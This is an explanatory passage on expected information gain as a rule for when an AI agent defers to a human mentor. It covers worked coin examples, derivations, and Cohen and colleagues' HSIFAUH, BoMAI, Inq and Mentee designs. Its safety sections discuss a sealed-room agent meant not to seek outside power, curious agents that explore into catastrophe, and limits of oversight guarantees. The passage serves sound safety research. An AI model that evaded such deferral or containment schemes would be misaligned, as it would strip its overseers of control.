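# Expected information gain as a rule for when an AI system should ask a human, and how neural networks approximate it

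## What is expected information gain, and what has it to do with asking a human?

Expected information gain (EIG) is how much a learner expects the answer to a question to reduce its uncertainty. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to choose which experiment to run. In machine learning, it also serves as a rule for when a system should ask a human. The system asks if the expected gain is large and otherwise continues alone.

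A learner here is a program that improves with data. It can send queries to a labeller, the human who answers them. A query may ask for a label (is this email spam?), a preference (which of these two summaries is better?) or an action (what would you do here?). A labeller who supplies actions is also called a demonstrator or mentor. Reward models, which are networks that score another system's outputs, are usually trained on preferences. Preferences don't require separate mathematics, because they can be handled as labels. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) treats "is the first item better than the second?" as an ordinary yes-or-no label on a pair.

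The labeller's time is scarce. If a system performs a task often, people can label only a small fraction of the cases by hand, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. AI agents that carry out errands for people face the same shortage. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe agents that receive an underspecified request and must either act on it as it stands or interrupt the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person whose attention several agents share. An agent in that model can search for missing information itself. Once it has no other work left, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. Giving an agent more work that it can do without the missing information can make it ask sooner, presumably because it can do that work while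 it waits.

When human input is scarce, a learner can face two different decisions. In active learning, it has a pool of unlabelled items and a budget, and it must pick which items to send to the labeller. Only the ranking of the items matters, so an estimator that doubled the EIG of every item would pick the same ones. In the middle of a task, a system faces a single situation and must either act or defer, which means letting the human choose the action. It has no pool to rank, so it compares the EIG with a threshold, and doubling every estimate would change how often it defers.

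### Beliefs, and how spread out they are

The calculation starts from a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible answers to every query. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is one hypothesis. The learner's belief distribution, or posterior, is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis given the data seen so far. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

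A coin toss is a simple enough example to calculate expected information gain by hand. The query is which way the coin landed, and the labeller answers heads or tails. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, and gives each a probability of one half.

Belief entropy measures how spread out these beliefs are. Writing $w(\theta)$ for the probability of hypothesis $\theta$, it is

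$$H(w) = -\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\log_2 w(\theta).$$

It is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and exactly 1 bit for an even split between two. (Papers that use natural logarithms count in nats; a bit is about 0.69 nats.)

The learner predicts the next toss by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by its beliefs. This average is called the Bayes mixture. Here the chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Applying the entropy formula to the possible answers instead of the hypotheses gives the predictive entropy, which measures the learner's uncertainty about the next answer, whatever the cause. For a 50% chance of heads, it is 1 bit.

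The last ingredient is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If $p$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and $q$ is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits, but swapping them gives 0.74 bits.

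### Two coins with the same predictive entropy

In the first example, a learner is certain that its coin is fair. It gives heads a 50% chance, so its predictive entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. Its belief entropy is 0, and no toss will change its beliefs, so the EIG of asking is 0.

The learner split evenly between 90% and 10% also gives heads a 50% chance, so its predictive entropy is 1 bit too. But if the coin lands heads, the learner's probability for the 90% hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its belief entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. Tails does the same for the 10% hypothesis. The EIG is 0.53 bits because belief entropy falls by that amount either way.

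The two learners make identical predictions, so their predictions alone can't distinguish them. The certain learner's uncertainty is all aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even if the learner knew the right hypothesis. Of the split learner's 1 bit of uncertainty, 0.47 bits are aleatoric, since a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is still somewhat unpredictable. The other 0.53 bits are epistemic, meaning that more data could remove them. EIG counts only the epistemic part.

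A rule that asks wherever predictive entropy is high will therefore spend the labeller's time on questions whose answers are close to random. Houlsby and colleagues report this problem in classification, where such a rule keeps querying points near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the observations are noisy. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that ranking queries by predictive entropy is the same as ranking them by EIG if the measurement noise is the same for every query, because the aleatoric part is then constant. Human answers are unlikely to meet that condition, because people agree almost unanimously about some pairs of summaries and split about evenly on others.

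Belief entropy cannot replace EIG either. Suppose someone offers the split learner a toss of a different coin that it knows is fair. Its belief entropy is still 1 bit, but the toss has an EIG of 0 because both hypotheses are about the first coin. Belief entropy depends only on the learner's beliefs, while EIG also depends on the query. When there are finitely many hypotheses and answers, EIG is at most the smaller of the belief entropy and the predictive entropy, so a yes-or-no query never has an EIG above 1 bit.

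### Four ways to write the same quantity

Papers define EIG in several ways that look unrelated. Write $x$ for the query, $y$ for the answer, $w_y$ for the beliefs after answer $y$, $p_\theta$ for the prediction that hypothesis $\theta$ makes about the answer, and $\bar p$ for the Bayes mixture. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EIG}(x) &= H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(w_y)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(w_y\,\|\,w)\big] \\
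&= H(\bar p) - \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,H(p_\theta) \\
&= \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p).
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over the answers, weighted by their probabilities in the Bayes mixture, so the expectation is the learner's, given its present beliefs. In words, the four lines are the expected fall in belief entropy, the expected KL divergence from the new beliefs to the old, the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction, and the weighted average KL divergence from each hypothesis to the mixture. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between hypothesis and answer.

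The four agree because of Bayes' rule, which one can rearrange as

$$\frac{w_y(\theta)}{w(\theta)} = \frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The left side is the factor by which an answer raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. The right side is the probability that the hypothesis gave that answer, divided by the probability that the mixture gave it. We take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of hypothesis and answer, weighting each pair by the probability that the learner gives it. Averaging the left side over hypotheses for a fixed answer yields $\mathrm{KL}(w_y\|w)$, and averaging that over answers yields the second line. Averaging the right side over answers for a fixed hypothesis yields $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|\bar p)$, and averaging that over hypotheses yields the fourth line. Since the two sides were equal before averaging, the second and fourth lines are equal.

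The two entropy lines come from writing the logarithm of each ratio as a difference of two logarithms and averaging them separately. On the left, the new beliefs contribute minus their expected entropy. The old beliefs contribute their present entropy, because averaging the new beliefs over the possible answers gives back the old ones. The same split on the right gives predictive entropy minus average entropy per hypothesis.

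The agreement holds on average but can fail for a single answer. The split learner is too symmetrical to show this, so the next example uses a learner that is 90% confident that its coin lands heads 90% of the time and gives the other 10% to the opposite bias. Its belief entropy is 0.47 bits.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | New belief in the 90% hypothesis | New belief entropy (bits) | Fall in belief entropy (bits) | KL, new beliefs to old (bits) |
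|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| Weighted average | | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Tails leaves this learner less certain than before, raising entropy by half a bit. Yet measured by KL divergence, tails was by far the more informative answer, because it overturned a confident opinion. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) explains that KL divergence shows that beliefs have changed, but not whether the earlier or the later distribution is more informative. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) notes that the two measures agree in expectation. A particular answer can raise entropy, but the expected reduction is never negative, and it is zero only if the answer is independent of which hypothesis is true.

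For this learner, the fourth line of the formula shows how much each hypothesis contributes to the 0.21 bits, which the other three lines do not. The favoured hypothesis predicts almost the same thing as the mixture, so it contributes only 0.03 bits. The hypothesis with a 10% share of belief contributes the other 0.18. When a learner is fairly confident, most of the expected information gain can come from a hypothesis it considers unlikely but that predicts something quite different.

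Each form suits a different use. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an inferential reading of EIG from a predictive one. In the inferential reading, EIG measures how far the answer will move beliefs about the hypotheses. In the predictive reading, it measures how much knowing the true hypothesis would explain about the answer. The predictive reading is more convenient for neural networks, since a network may have millions of weights while the answer is often only a yes or a no. Houlsby and colleagues built their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), on the third line. It looks for queries where the learner's overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis alone gives a confident prediction, which can happen only if the hypotheses disagree.

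All four forms depend on the learner's beliefs before the query. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) gives the example of a doctor with two blood tests for one condition. Test A practically never misses the condition but gives a false alarm in half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. If the doctor starts from a 50% chance that the patient has the condition, the two tests have the same EIG, about 0.22 nats. Test A has the higher EIG if the starting probability is a little above 50%, and test B does if it is a little below.

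### Knowledge or decisions

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced the measure, deriving it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. EIG therefore differs from the value of information, which is the expected improvement in decisions from an answer. For example, if the same action is best under every hypothesis that a learner still considers, a question that reveals the true hypothesis may have high EIG but no value of information, because the answer won't change what the learner does.

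Houlsby and colleagues concede that most learners are ultimately meant to perform well, but they defend EIG on practical grounds. The expected improvement in decisions is often very hard to compute, and the designer may not know in advance which decisions the learner will face or how bad each mistake will be. *Optimal experimental design* credits a more principled defence to José Bernardo's 1979 work. In this defence, the learner's decision is what beliefs to report, and the report is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. EIG is then exactly the improvement in score that the learner expects from the answer. This makes EIG a value of information for a learner whose only task is to hold accurate beliefs.

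MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought the idea to machine learning, and MacKay's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), made it part of a wider Bayesian treatment of neural networks. MacKay recognized that one must specify what the information should be about, and three different specifications led to three criteria for choosing data. All three assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, an assumption now known as realizability, and MacKay warned that this might be their main weakness. Work in this area continues. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which uses a form of information gain to teach language models when to ask for clarification, cites MacKay's 1992 paper.

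### How the safety question arose

In these uses, a poor estimate of EIG wastes some labels or laboratory time. The stakes are higher when EIG determines whether an AI system acts without supervision. Michael Cohen, then at Oxford, used EIG this way in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, where a human mentor takes over more often the more the system expects to learn. Later, in a September 2019 online discussion titled "Just Imitate Humans?", Cohen sketched a system that imitates people and defers to them whenever the EIG of their next action is high enough.

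Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, noted that this resembled the counterfactual oracle, a scheme Dai later explained in a separate post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In that scheme, humans label randomly chosen episodes. As long as the learner cannot predict which episodes will be chosen, they do not differ systematically from the rest. Random selection requires no estimates, whereas a system that selects by EIG must first calculate it. Dai asked Cohen whether machine learning could do this calculation directly or would need an approximation, and whether an approximation could be a safety issue. Cohen replied that an exact calculation was intractable and that approximating it would make the system less efficient but not less safe. Cohen also warned against inferring EIG directly from a network's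 output probabilities, since a model that gives heads a probability of 50% may be very certain that the coin is fair.

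## How does a threshold on information gain decide when a system defers?

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen sketched a system called HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH". Cohen pictured a household whose members take turns at a computer, writing code or managing others. The system learns from their choices and gradually makes more of the choices itself.

### One step of HSIFAUH

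The hypotheses are computer programs. Each program reads what the household has seen and done so far, along with a supply of random bits, and outputs the next action. Such a program computes a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. HSIFAUH starts with a prior probability for each program and goes through the same cycle at every step:

1. It calculates the EIG of seeing what a human would do next.
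2. If the EIG is above a fixed threshold, ε, it defers. A person chooses the action, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the programs.
3. If the EIG is below ε, it draws an action at random from the Bayes mixture and leaves its beliefs as they were.

The split learner from the coin example shows this cycle. Heads and tails now stand for two actions, and the learner is undecided between a human who picks heads 90% of the time and one who picks it 10% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the learner defers at first because the EIG is 0.53 bits. If the human picks heads, the EIG falls to 0.21 bits and the learner defers again. A second heads lowers the EIG to 0.03 bits, and the learner starts acting alone. It then picks heads 89% of the time, so it copies the human's variability as well as the human's favourite action.

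Step 3 does not update the beliefs because an action that the system drew from its own mixture is not evidence about humans. If the split learner did update on its own draws, an early run of heads would raise its belief in the heads-loving human, which would make further heads more likely. It would eventually become certain of one of the two hypotheses, picked by chance, and its EIG would fall to zero without a human doing anything.

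Wei Dai pointed out that if the system draws each action separately, it might follow one program now and a different one a moment later. Someone who asked it about the weather twice could be told that it is sunny and then that it is raining. Cohen proposed drawing a whole run of unaided actions together, which amounts to picking one program, with probability equal to the system's belief in it, and following it until a human next steps in. Actions before and after a human's turn can still be inconsistent, but this happens less often as the system defers less.

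Deferral also changes the human, who will remember having stepped in, and a program that ignores this will predict the person's next action badly. Dai wondered whether a system that predicted this problem would expect to learn something at every step, and so never stop asking. The two agreed on a remedy, which is to give the programs a record of which past actions humans chose, so that they can take the person's memories into account.

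### What the threshold guarantees

Cohen chose this rule partly because it limits how wrong the system can be when it acts alone. The limit follows from the fourth way of writing EIG, as the average KL divergence from each hypothesis's prediction to the mixture. Write $\theta^*$ for the human's true policy. No term in the average is negative, so the whole is at least as large as the term for the truth:

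$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)\;\ge\; w(\theta^*)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\bar p).$$

If the EIG is below ε, dividing by the belief in the truth gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\bar p) \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{w(\theta^*)}.$$

The left side measures how badly the mixture predicts the human's actions. Because of the order of its arguments, this measure penalizes the mixture more for missing actions the human would take than for adding actions the human would never take.

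How useful this bound is depends on its denominator, the probability the learner gives the true policy. With ε = 0.001 nats and a probability of 0.01, the divergence is below 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's probability for any action is then within about 22 percentage points of the human's, which is a loose but real guarantee. If the probability is one in a million, the bound is 1,000 nats, which is too large to be useful. The mixture includes the true policy with weight $w(\theta^*)$, so the divergence can never exceed $\ln(1/w(\theta^*))$, or 13.8 nats in this case, whatever the threshold. The threshold would have to be below about 0.000014 nats for the bound to improve on that ceiling.

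EIG weights each hypothesis's disagreement with the mixture by the learner's belief in that hypothesis, including the true one. If the learner considers the true policy very unlikely, that policy can disagree strongly with the mixture and still barely raise the EIG.

The learner also can't work out how good its guarantee is, because that depends on the probability it assigns to the true policy, and it doesn't know which policy is true. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2019 paper on unambitious AI, where the same unknown factor links the EIG to the prediction error. A designer therefore can't simply calculate which ε will give a desired accuracy.

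However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that the learner's belief in the truth, $w(\theta^*)$, stays above some positive level forever, with probability 1, provided that it starts above zero. The proof uses the reciprocal, $1/w(\theta^*)$. An answer $y$ multiplies this reciprocal by $\bar p(y)/p_{\theta^*}(y)$, and the true policy produces that answer with probability $p_{\theta^*}(y)$. Averaging over answers cancels $p_{\theta^*}(y)$ and leaves a sum of mixture probabilities, which is at most 1, so the reciprocal doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. The learner therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever giving the truth less than a tenth of its prior probability.

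This guarantee is reassuring if the true policy's prior probability was 0.01. If it was one in a million, the learner needs a lot of evidence for the true policy before the guarantee is useful, and the threshold doesn't ensure that it gets that evidence first. The argument also assumes that the true policy is in the set the learner considers (realizability), because it divides by the learner's belief in that policy.

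### Why the learner asks less and less

A rule that kept deferring forever would be safe but of little use. HSIFAUH's queries run out because the learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty. EIG is also the expected fall in belief entropy, and these falls add up over successive queries. The expected total is the entropy of the prior, minus whatever entropy the learner expects to have left at the end. Entropy can't be negative, so the total can't exceed $H(w_0)$, the entropy of the prior. Since the learner asks only when the EIG is above ε, each query uses up more than ε of this budget. If $N$ is the number of queries over the learner's whole lifetime, then

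$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{H(w_0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a job involves twelve kinds of situation, with three possible actions in each. The learner starts with a uniform prior over the 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 policies that assign a fixed action to each kind of situation. The entropy of this prior is 12 × ln 3, or about 13.18 nats. With a threshold of ε = 0.01 nats, the expected number of queries under this prior is at most about 1,318.

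In this example the actual number is 12. The first answer in each situation settles what the human does there, so it yields ln 3 = 1.10 nats, over a hundred times the threshold. The bound is close to the actual number only when nearly every answer yields barely more than ε, which could happen if the human's choices were very noisy.

The expectation in the bound averages over all the policies the learner considers, weighted by the learner's prior, but the actual human follows only one of them. If the prior gives that policy a low probability, the human will keep giving answers to which the learner assigned low probability, and such answers can raise belief entropy.

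With the threshold at 0.1 bits, the coin learner that begins 90% confident in the heads-loving human stops asking once heads leads tails by one or tails leads heads by three. It makes 1.2 queries on average if its favoured hypothesis is right and 3.2 if the other is right. Its forecast is 1.4, the average of the two weighted by its initial confidence. If the other hypothesis is right, it also has an 11% chance of stopping while 98.8% confident in the wrong human.

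A much weaker limit still holds under the true policy. The learner's average includes the true policy with weight $w_0(\theta^*)$, its prior probability, so the expected count under the true policy can't exceed the learner's bound divided by that probability. For the 531,441 policies, this raises the bound from 1,318 to about 700 million. The actual number in that example is still 12, so the limit is more useful as a proof that the number of queries is finite than as an estimate of it.

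A smaller ε tightens the guarantee on unaided actions but loosens the bound on queries by the same factor. In the twelve-situation job, a designer would need a threshold of about 0.0000002 nats to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats from the first step. The learner's own bound would then rise to about 70 million queries. The rule is workable because learning usually raises the belief in the truth, so a moderate ε gives a better guarantee later than at the start.

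### BoMAI: deferring with a probability

HSIFAUH only imitates, but Cohen had already used EIG in reinforcement learning agents, which pursue a goal of their own and learn from experience which actions bring the most reward. These agents choose between exploiting (taking the action that looks best now) and exploring (trying something else to learn). In some of Cohen's designs, the agent explores by deferring to a human mentor.

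The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes one such agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator gives it tasks and rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so that reward is fixed before BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world. The idea is that such an agent has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

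BoMAI has two belief distributions, one over models of the world and one over policies that the mentor might be following. Before each episode it calculates how much it expects to learn about both if the mentor takes over. It then defers for the entire episode with probability

$$p = \min\{1,\; \eta \cdot \mathrm{EIG}\},$$

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. In the other episodes it plans for the highest reward according to its single most probable model of the world. As with HSIFAUH, only the mentor's own actions change its beliefs about the mentor, although every episode teaches it about the world.

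Replacing the fixed threshold with a probability $p$ that the mentor takes over changes what one can prove. The EIG is at least $p/\eta$, so each episode yields an expected gain of at least $p^2/\eta$. The prior's entropy limits the total gain as before, so the expected sum of $p^2$ over all episodes is at most $\eta$ times the prior's entropy, divided by the prior probability of the truth. Because this bound is finite, $p$ tends to zero.

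The sum of $p$ itself may still be infinite. If $p$ fell in proportion to one over the episode number, the mentor would keep stepping in forever, at longer and longer intervals. HSIFAUH makes a finite number of queries because it stops for good once the EIG stays below ε, but any remaining error can last. BoMAI keeps some chance of querying while it has anything left to learn from the mentor, which lets its predictions about what would happen under the mentor's policy become exact in the limit.

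Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suggest that people could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though further improvement would then no longer be guaranteed. Using EIG to decide when to defer produces this competence and gradually reduces the demand on the mentor's time. The separate argument that BoMAI won't seek outside power relies on the sealed room and on a prior that favours models of the world that need little memory during an episode.

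Both results describe behaviour in the limit, and this restriction matters more for safety than for performance. In the comments on Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Christiano remarked that safety in the limit is easier to achieve than Cohen suggested, if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong on the way there. Cohen answered that the design was meant to become safe for reasons that don't require dangerous behaviour in the meantime, and that the mentor could act in all of the first episodes. But Cohen conceded that this doesn't guarantee safety before the limit, because the proof needs BoMAI's model to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, and longer mentoring only delays the point at which it does.

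### Why a human does the exploring

An agent could also use EIG to direct its own exploration. Cohen and colleagues' Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, plans expeditions, which are sequences of actions with the highest possible EIG, and follows them with a probability that depends on that EIG. They proved that Inq's performance approaches the best possible in any environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes. In tests on a 20-by-20 grid with a single source of reward, Inq did about as well as BayesExp, an earlier information-seeking agent, and better than Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

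"Best possible" here means the best possible from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a permanent trap satisfies the definition, because nothing it could do from there would be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, with probability 1, any agent that meets the definition is eventually either destroyed or permanently unable to cause its own destruction, which they count as a form of incapacity. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, but it applies to Inq and the other known agents of this kind even without that assumption.

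The proof is about an agent that must do well in every possible world. However many times the agent has tried a course of action, there is a possible world that matches everything seen so far and in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything. If one of those things has even a small, fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

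Cohen had made the point more bluntly in the comments on the 2019 post, when Dai asked why BoMAI leaves exploration to a human. Cohen replied that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a "weird cheat code". That test might still yield information, but BoMAI's formula counts only what the agent expects to learn from watching the mentor, who doesn't need to run the test and won't.

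### Mentee

The 2020 paper also offers a replacement for Inq. Mentee takes over most of Inq's formula but hands the exploring to a mentor, and the paper sets itself a lower target, which is to do at least as well as the mentor. Unlike BoMAI it has no episodes, so it must decide at every step whether to defer. A single step may not teach it much. Some facts come to light only after several steps in a row, such as what lies at the end of a corridor. Mentee therefore considers bursts of mentoring of every length $m$, including bursts that could have started $k$ steps ago and would still be under way. It defers at time $t$ with probability

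$$\beta_t = \sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the EIG, as Mentee estimated it $k$ steps ago, of letting the mentor choose the next $m$ actions. The fractions in front keep the total from exceeding 1. One-step bursts can contribute at most a half to the probability of deferring, two-step bursts a sixth, and three-step bursts a twelfth. Mentee never commits to a whole burst in advance, so the sum also includes terms for bursts that have already begun. Without them, Mentee might have no real chance of completing a long burst.

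Cohen and colleagues explain that the formula is elaborate because simpler schedules can fail when the agent may be in any computable environment. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something it can observe only at increasingly rare moments. BayesExp is closer to HSIFAUH's rule because it explores whenever the EIG is above a threshold that shrinks over time, but it explores on its own rather than deferring to a human.

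The paper proves two theorems about Mentee. Both assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, that the prior has finite entropy, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted. The first theorem is that Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero, with probability 1. If the deferral probability kept rising above some fixed level, Mentee would eventually gain more information than its finite initial uncertainty allows.

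The second theorem is that the value of Mentee's policy, meaning the future reward it can expect, eventually comes to at least match that of the mentor's policy. Its proof contains the same inequality as HSIFAUH's guarantee:

$$(\text{true probability} - \text{predicted probability})^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{EIG}}{\text{belief in the truth}}.$$

These are the probabilities of any particular sequence of events while the mentor is in charge. As the EIG tends to zero and the probability Mentee assigns to the truth does not, its predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it constantly observes that policy in action. Mentee picks the policy it predicts will earn the most, so it can't keep earning less than the mentor would without finding out.

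The achievement is satisfying both theorems at once, since either would be easy to satisfy alone. An agent could match the mentor by always deferring, or take up none of the mentor's time by never deferring. An agent that stops copying its mentor can also surpass it.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation, a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor was deliberately weak. It avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's hypotheses about the mentor were all the policies that choose evenly among some set of directions in each cell. There are 15<sup>100</sup> such policies, or about 391 bits of uncertainty, but the calculation was feasible because Mentee could treat each cell separately. Cohen and colleagues set η to 0.1, so an expected gain of 10 bits would make deferral certain.

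Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its own mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The result illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the mentor knew every trap and its true policy was among those Mentee considered. But it shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, as long as it knows what to avoid.

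### Acting after the questions stop

Mentee's theorems concern reward and the rate of deferral, and neither guarantees that Mentee will avoid traps. The paper offers no guarantee of the agent's overall safety, "but at least its exploration is safe", and even that depends on a mentor whom people can trust not to cause the disaster in question. When Mentee exploits, it may generalize badly and fall into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Low EIG doesn't rule this out, because Mentee can expect to learn little from watching the mentor and still be wrong about an action the mentor never takes.

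A mentor who watched the agent and blocked dangerous actions would cover those steps too. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is the better solution if the mentor can recognize danger. But they worry that in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if the agent proposed them.

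HSIFAUH is less exposed to this problem because it has no reward to pursue. When it acts alone, it samples its actions from its prediction of what a human would do, so an action that no plausible human would take has little probability. Cohen still defends this approach. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction.

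## Why can expected information gain not be computed exactly?

The coin examples took only a few lines of arithmetic because the learner had two hypotheses and the query had two possible answers. A neural network that asks people questions faces four obstacles that were absent from those examples. It can't calculate its own belief distribution. There may be too many possible answers to list. Planning several queries together multiplies the number of possibilities. The formula for EIG also has an average inside a logarithm inside another average, so estimating it by random sampling is slow and gives biased results.

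### Beliefs that no one can calculate

The rescaling step in Bayes' rule requires a sum over every hypothesis. If each of a network's million weights could take only two values, the sum would have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> terms, a number about 300,000 digits long. HSIFAUH's sum is even harder to compute, because its hypotheses are programs. Some programs run forever without producing an action, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. So no computer can calculate HSIFAUH's mixture exactly, even with unlimited time.

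Practical systems estimate EIG from a sample of plausible hypotheses, and a bad sample can make the estimate poor even if the formula is sound. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had language models play 20 Questions by asking whichever question had the highest estimated EIG. The simplest way to sample a language model's hypotheses is to show it the questions and answers so far and ask it to guess. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often guessed things that earlier answers had ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues therefore discard guesses that conflict with earlier answers and give the rest equal probability. This filter raised the share of animals that GPT-4o identified in their test from 25% to 93%. When they simply prompted GPT-4o to ask an informative question, it identified 45%.

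### Too many answers, and too many sequences

A learner can consider both possible answers to an A-or-B preference question, but free-text replies are too numerous to consider one by one. If a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible replies of 20 pieces. Choudhury and colleagues restrict their questions to multiple choice because the entropy of free text is hard to estimate. Sequences of actions raise the same problem. Mentee considers bursts of mentoring of every length, and a mentor who can move in four directions has about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to take 50 steps.

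A system that plans ahead has to consider the questions it could ask as well as the answers it could get. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sequences of answers. If the system can choose from ten questions at each turn, there are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible sequences of questions and answers.

Most systems avoid this by choosing one query at a time, but the best next query isn't always part of the best set of queries. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line twice to make the pieces as even as possible. Someone planning one cut at a time would cut at the middle and then at a quarter, but cutting at one third and two thirds makes all three pieces equal.

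One remedy is to do the planning in advance by training a network on simulated sessions. The network learns to choose each question based on the answers so far, so as to maximize the information gained over the whole session. In one test, simulated participants answered 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" The network gained between 5.0 and 5.1 nats in total, compared with about 4.5 for a specialized method that picked one question at a time. It chose all 20 questions in less than 0.1 seconds, while the other method took 25 seconds. Planning may not explain the whole improvement, since the network also avoids the errors that come from approximating beliefs after every answer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using information gain as the training reward, and reports that the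 skill transfers to subjects outside the training data.

### Nested Monte Carlo

Even a single query is awkward if its answers are too numerous to list. Written out in full, the fourth form of EIG is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\Big[\log p_\theta(y) - \log \underbrace{\sum_{\theta'} w(\theta')\,p_{\theta'}(y)}_{\bar p(y)}\Big].$$

The outer average runs over pairs of hypothesis and answer. Ordinary Monte Carlo would estimate it by drawing such pairs at random and averaging the results. But each result contains the mixture's probability $\bar p(y)$, which is itself an average over all hypotheses and differs from one answer to the next. Nested Monte Carlo estimates that too:

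1. Draw a hypothesis from the learner's beliefs and simulate an answer from it.
2. Draw $M$ more hypotheses and average the probabilities they give to that answer.
3. Divide the first hypothesis's probability for the answer by this average, and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat the first three steps $N$ times and average the logarithms.

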